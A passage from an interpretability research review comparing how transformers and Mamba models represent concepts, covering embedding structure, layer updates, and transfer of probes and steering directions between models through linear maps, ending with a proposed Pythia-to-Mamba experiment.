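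Much of the structure also came from the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from other documents, the transformer's score fell from 85.4 to 28.8. These results don't extend to activations deeper in the network, because the embeddings come before any layer has processed the context. They show that the same property can be read from both architectures, but they don't compare how the two models arrange numbers.

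The first 4% of Pythia's training covered about 12 billion tokens, slightly more than Fu and colleagues used for their entire training runs. This is consistent with the early match between Pythia and Mamba.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) compares how layers change activations in Pythia, DistilGPT2 and two small Mamba models. For each token, Yoo found 64 tokens with similar activations and fitted a simple map that predicts the token's activation at the next layer from its current one, without using other tokens in the text. The predicted update pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one in both the transformers and the Mamba models.

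Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite this as evidence of convergence, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Yoo compared each model's updates with a prediction fitted to the same model, and never compared Mamba's updates with Pythia's. Both models could have highly predictable updates and still change their representations of the same word in unrelated ways.

### Carrying a probe from one model to another

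The most direct test of a shared concept space is to train a probe in one model and use it in the other. Copying the probe's weights doesn't work, even when the models have the same shape, because the weights refer to one model's coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations. Probes copied between them scored 48.0 on average, where 50 is chance, compared with 96.6 for probes used in their own model. Describing each activation relative to 300 anchor examples raised the transferred score to 94.0.

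Researchers can instead fit a linear map between the two models' activations for the same text. Suppose such maps give $h_B \approx M_{A \to B}\, h_A + b$ and $h_A \approx M_{B \to A}\, h_B + b'$. A steering direction $\delta$, which a researcher adds to activations to push the model towards a concept, becomes $M_{A \to B}\,\delta$ in model B. A probe $w$ moves differently. It scores activations from model A as $w^\top h_A$, and substituting the second map gives

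$$w^\top h_A \approx \big(M_{B \to A}^\top w\big)^\top h_B + \text{constant},$$

so the probe's weights in model B are $M_{B \to A}^\top w$. The maps never see the concept's labels, so a transferred probe can succeed only if both models encode the concept along directions that ordinary text puts into correspondence.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred truthfulness and sentiment probes among two transformers, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and a hybrid, Qwen3.5-9B. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if chance is 0.50 and the target's own probe scored 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85% would score 0.84.

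Steering directions transferred less well in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only three of the 12 were clear enough to classify under the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. Even within one model, the best direction for reading a concept differed from the best direction for steering it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Two models could therefore share a direction for reading a concept but have different directions for steering it.

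*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also found that steering transfers unevenly. Directions for changing the language of a response, transferred to a larger Gemma model, worked nearly as well as that model's own directions for some languages but poorly for others.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) moved activations between two hybrids with different recurrences, Qwen3.5 with Gated DeltaNet and Granite-4.0-H with Mamba-2. It took the output of the layers that specify which item to retrieve from the context, passed it through a linear map, and inserted it into the other model. Retrieval success was 0.98 from Qwen to Granite and 0.91 in reverse, compared with 1.00 and 0.97 when the output came from the same model. This is good evidence that different recurrences can produce interchangeable signals, but both models also contain attention.

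There appears to be no published experiment that transfers a probe or a steering direction from a transformer to an attention-free Mamba model. Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B would suit such an experiment well because they share a tokeniser. A researcher could fit maps between the two models' activations on web text, train a probe for a T-REx relation in Pythia, and test it in Mamba. Using activations saved just before the answer would rule out word identity as an explanation for the result. A map fitted on randomly paired tokens would provide the baseline.

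The difference in spread could affect this test because Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps by ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so underuses directions with little variance in the model the map starts from. Moving a steering direction from Pythia to Mamba requires a map that starts from Pythia, where one direction dominates, while moving a probe the same way requires a map that starts from Mamba. Steering might therefore transfer worse than probing for reasons unrelated to the concept. Whitening both models' activations before fitting the maps would reduce that risk.
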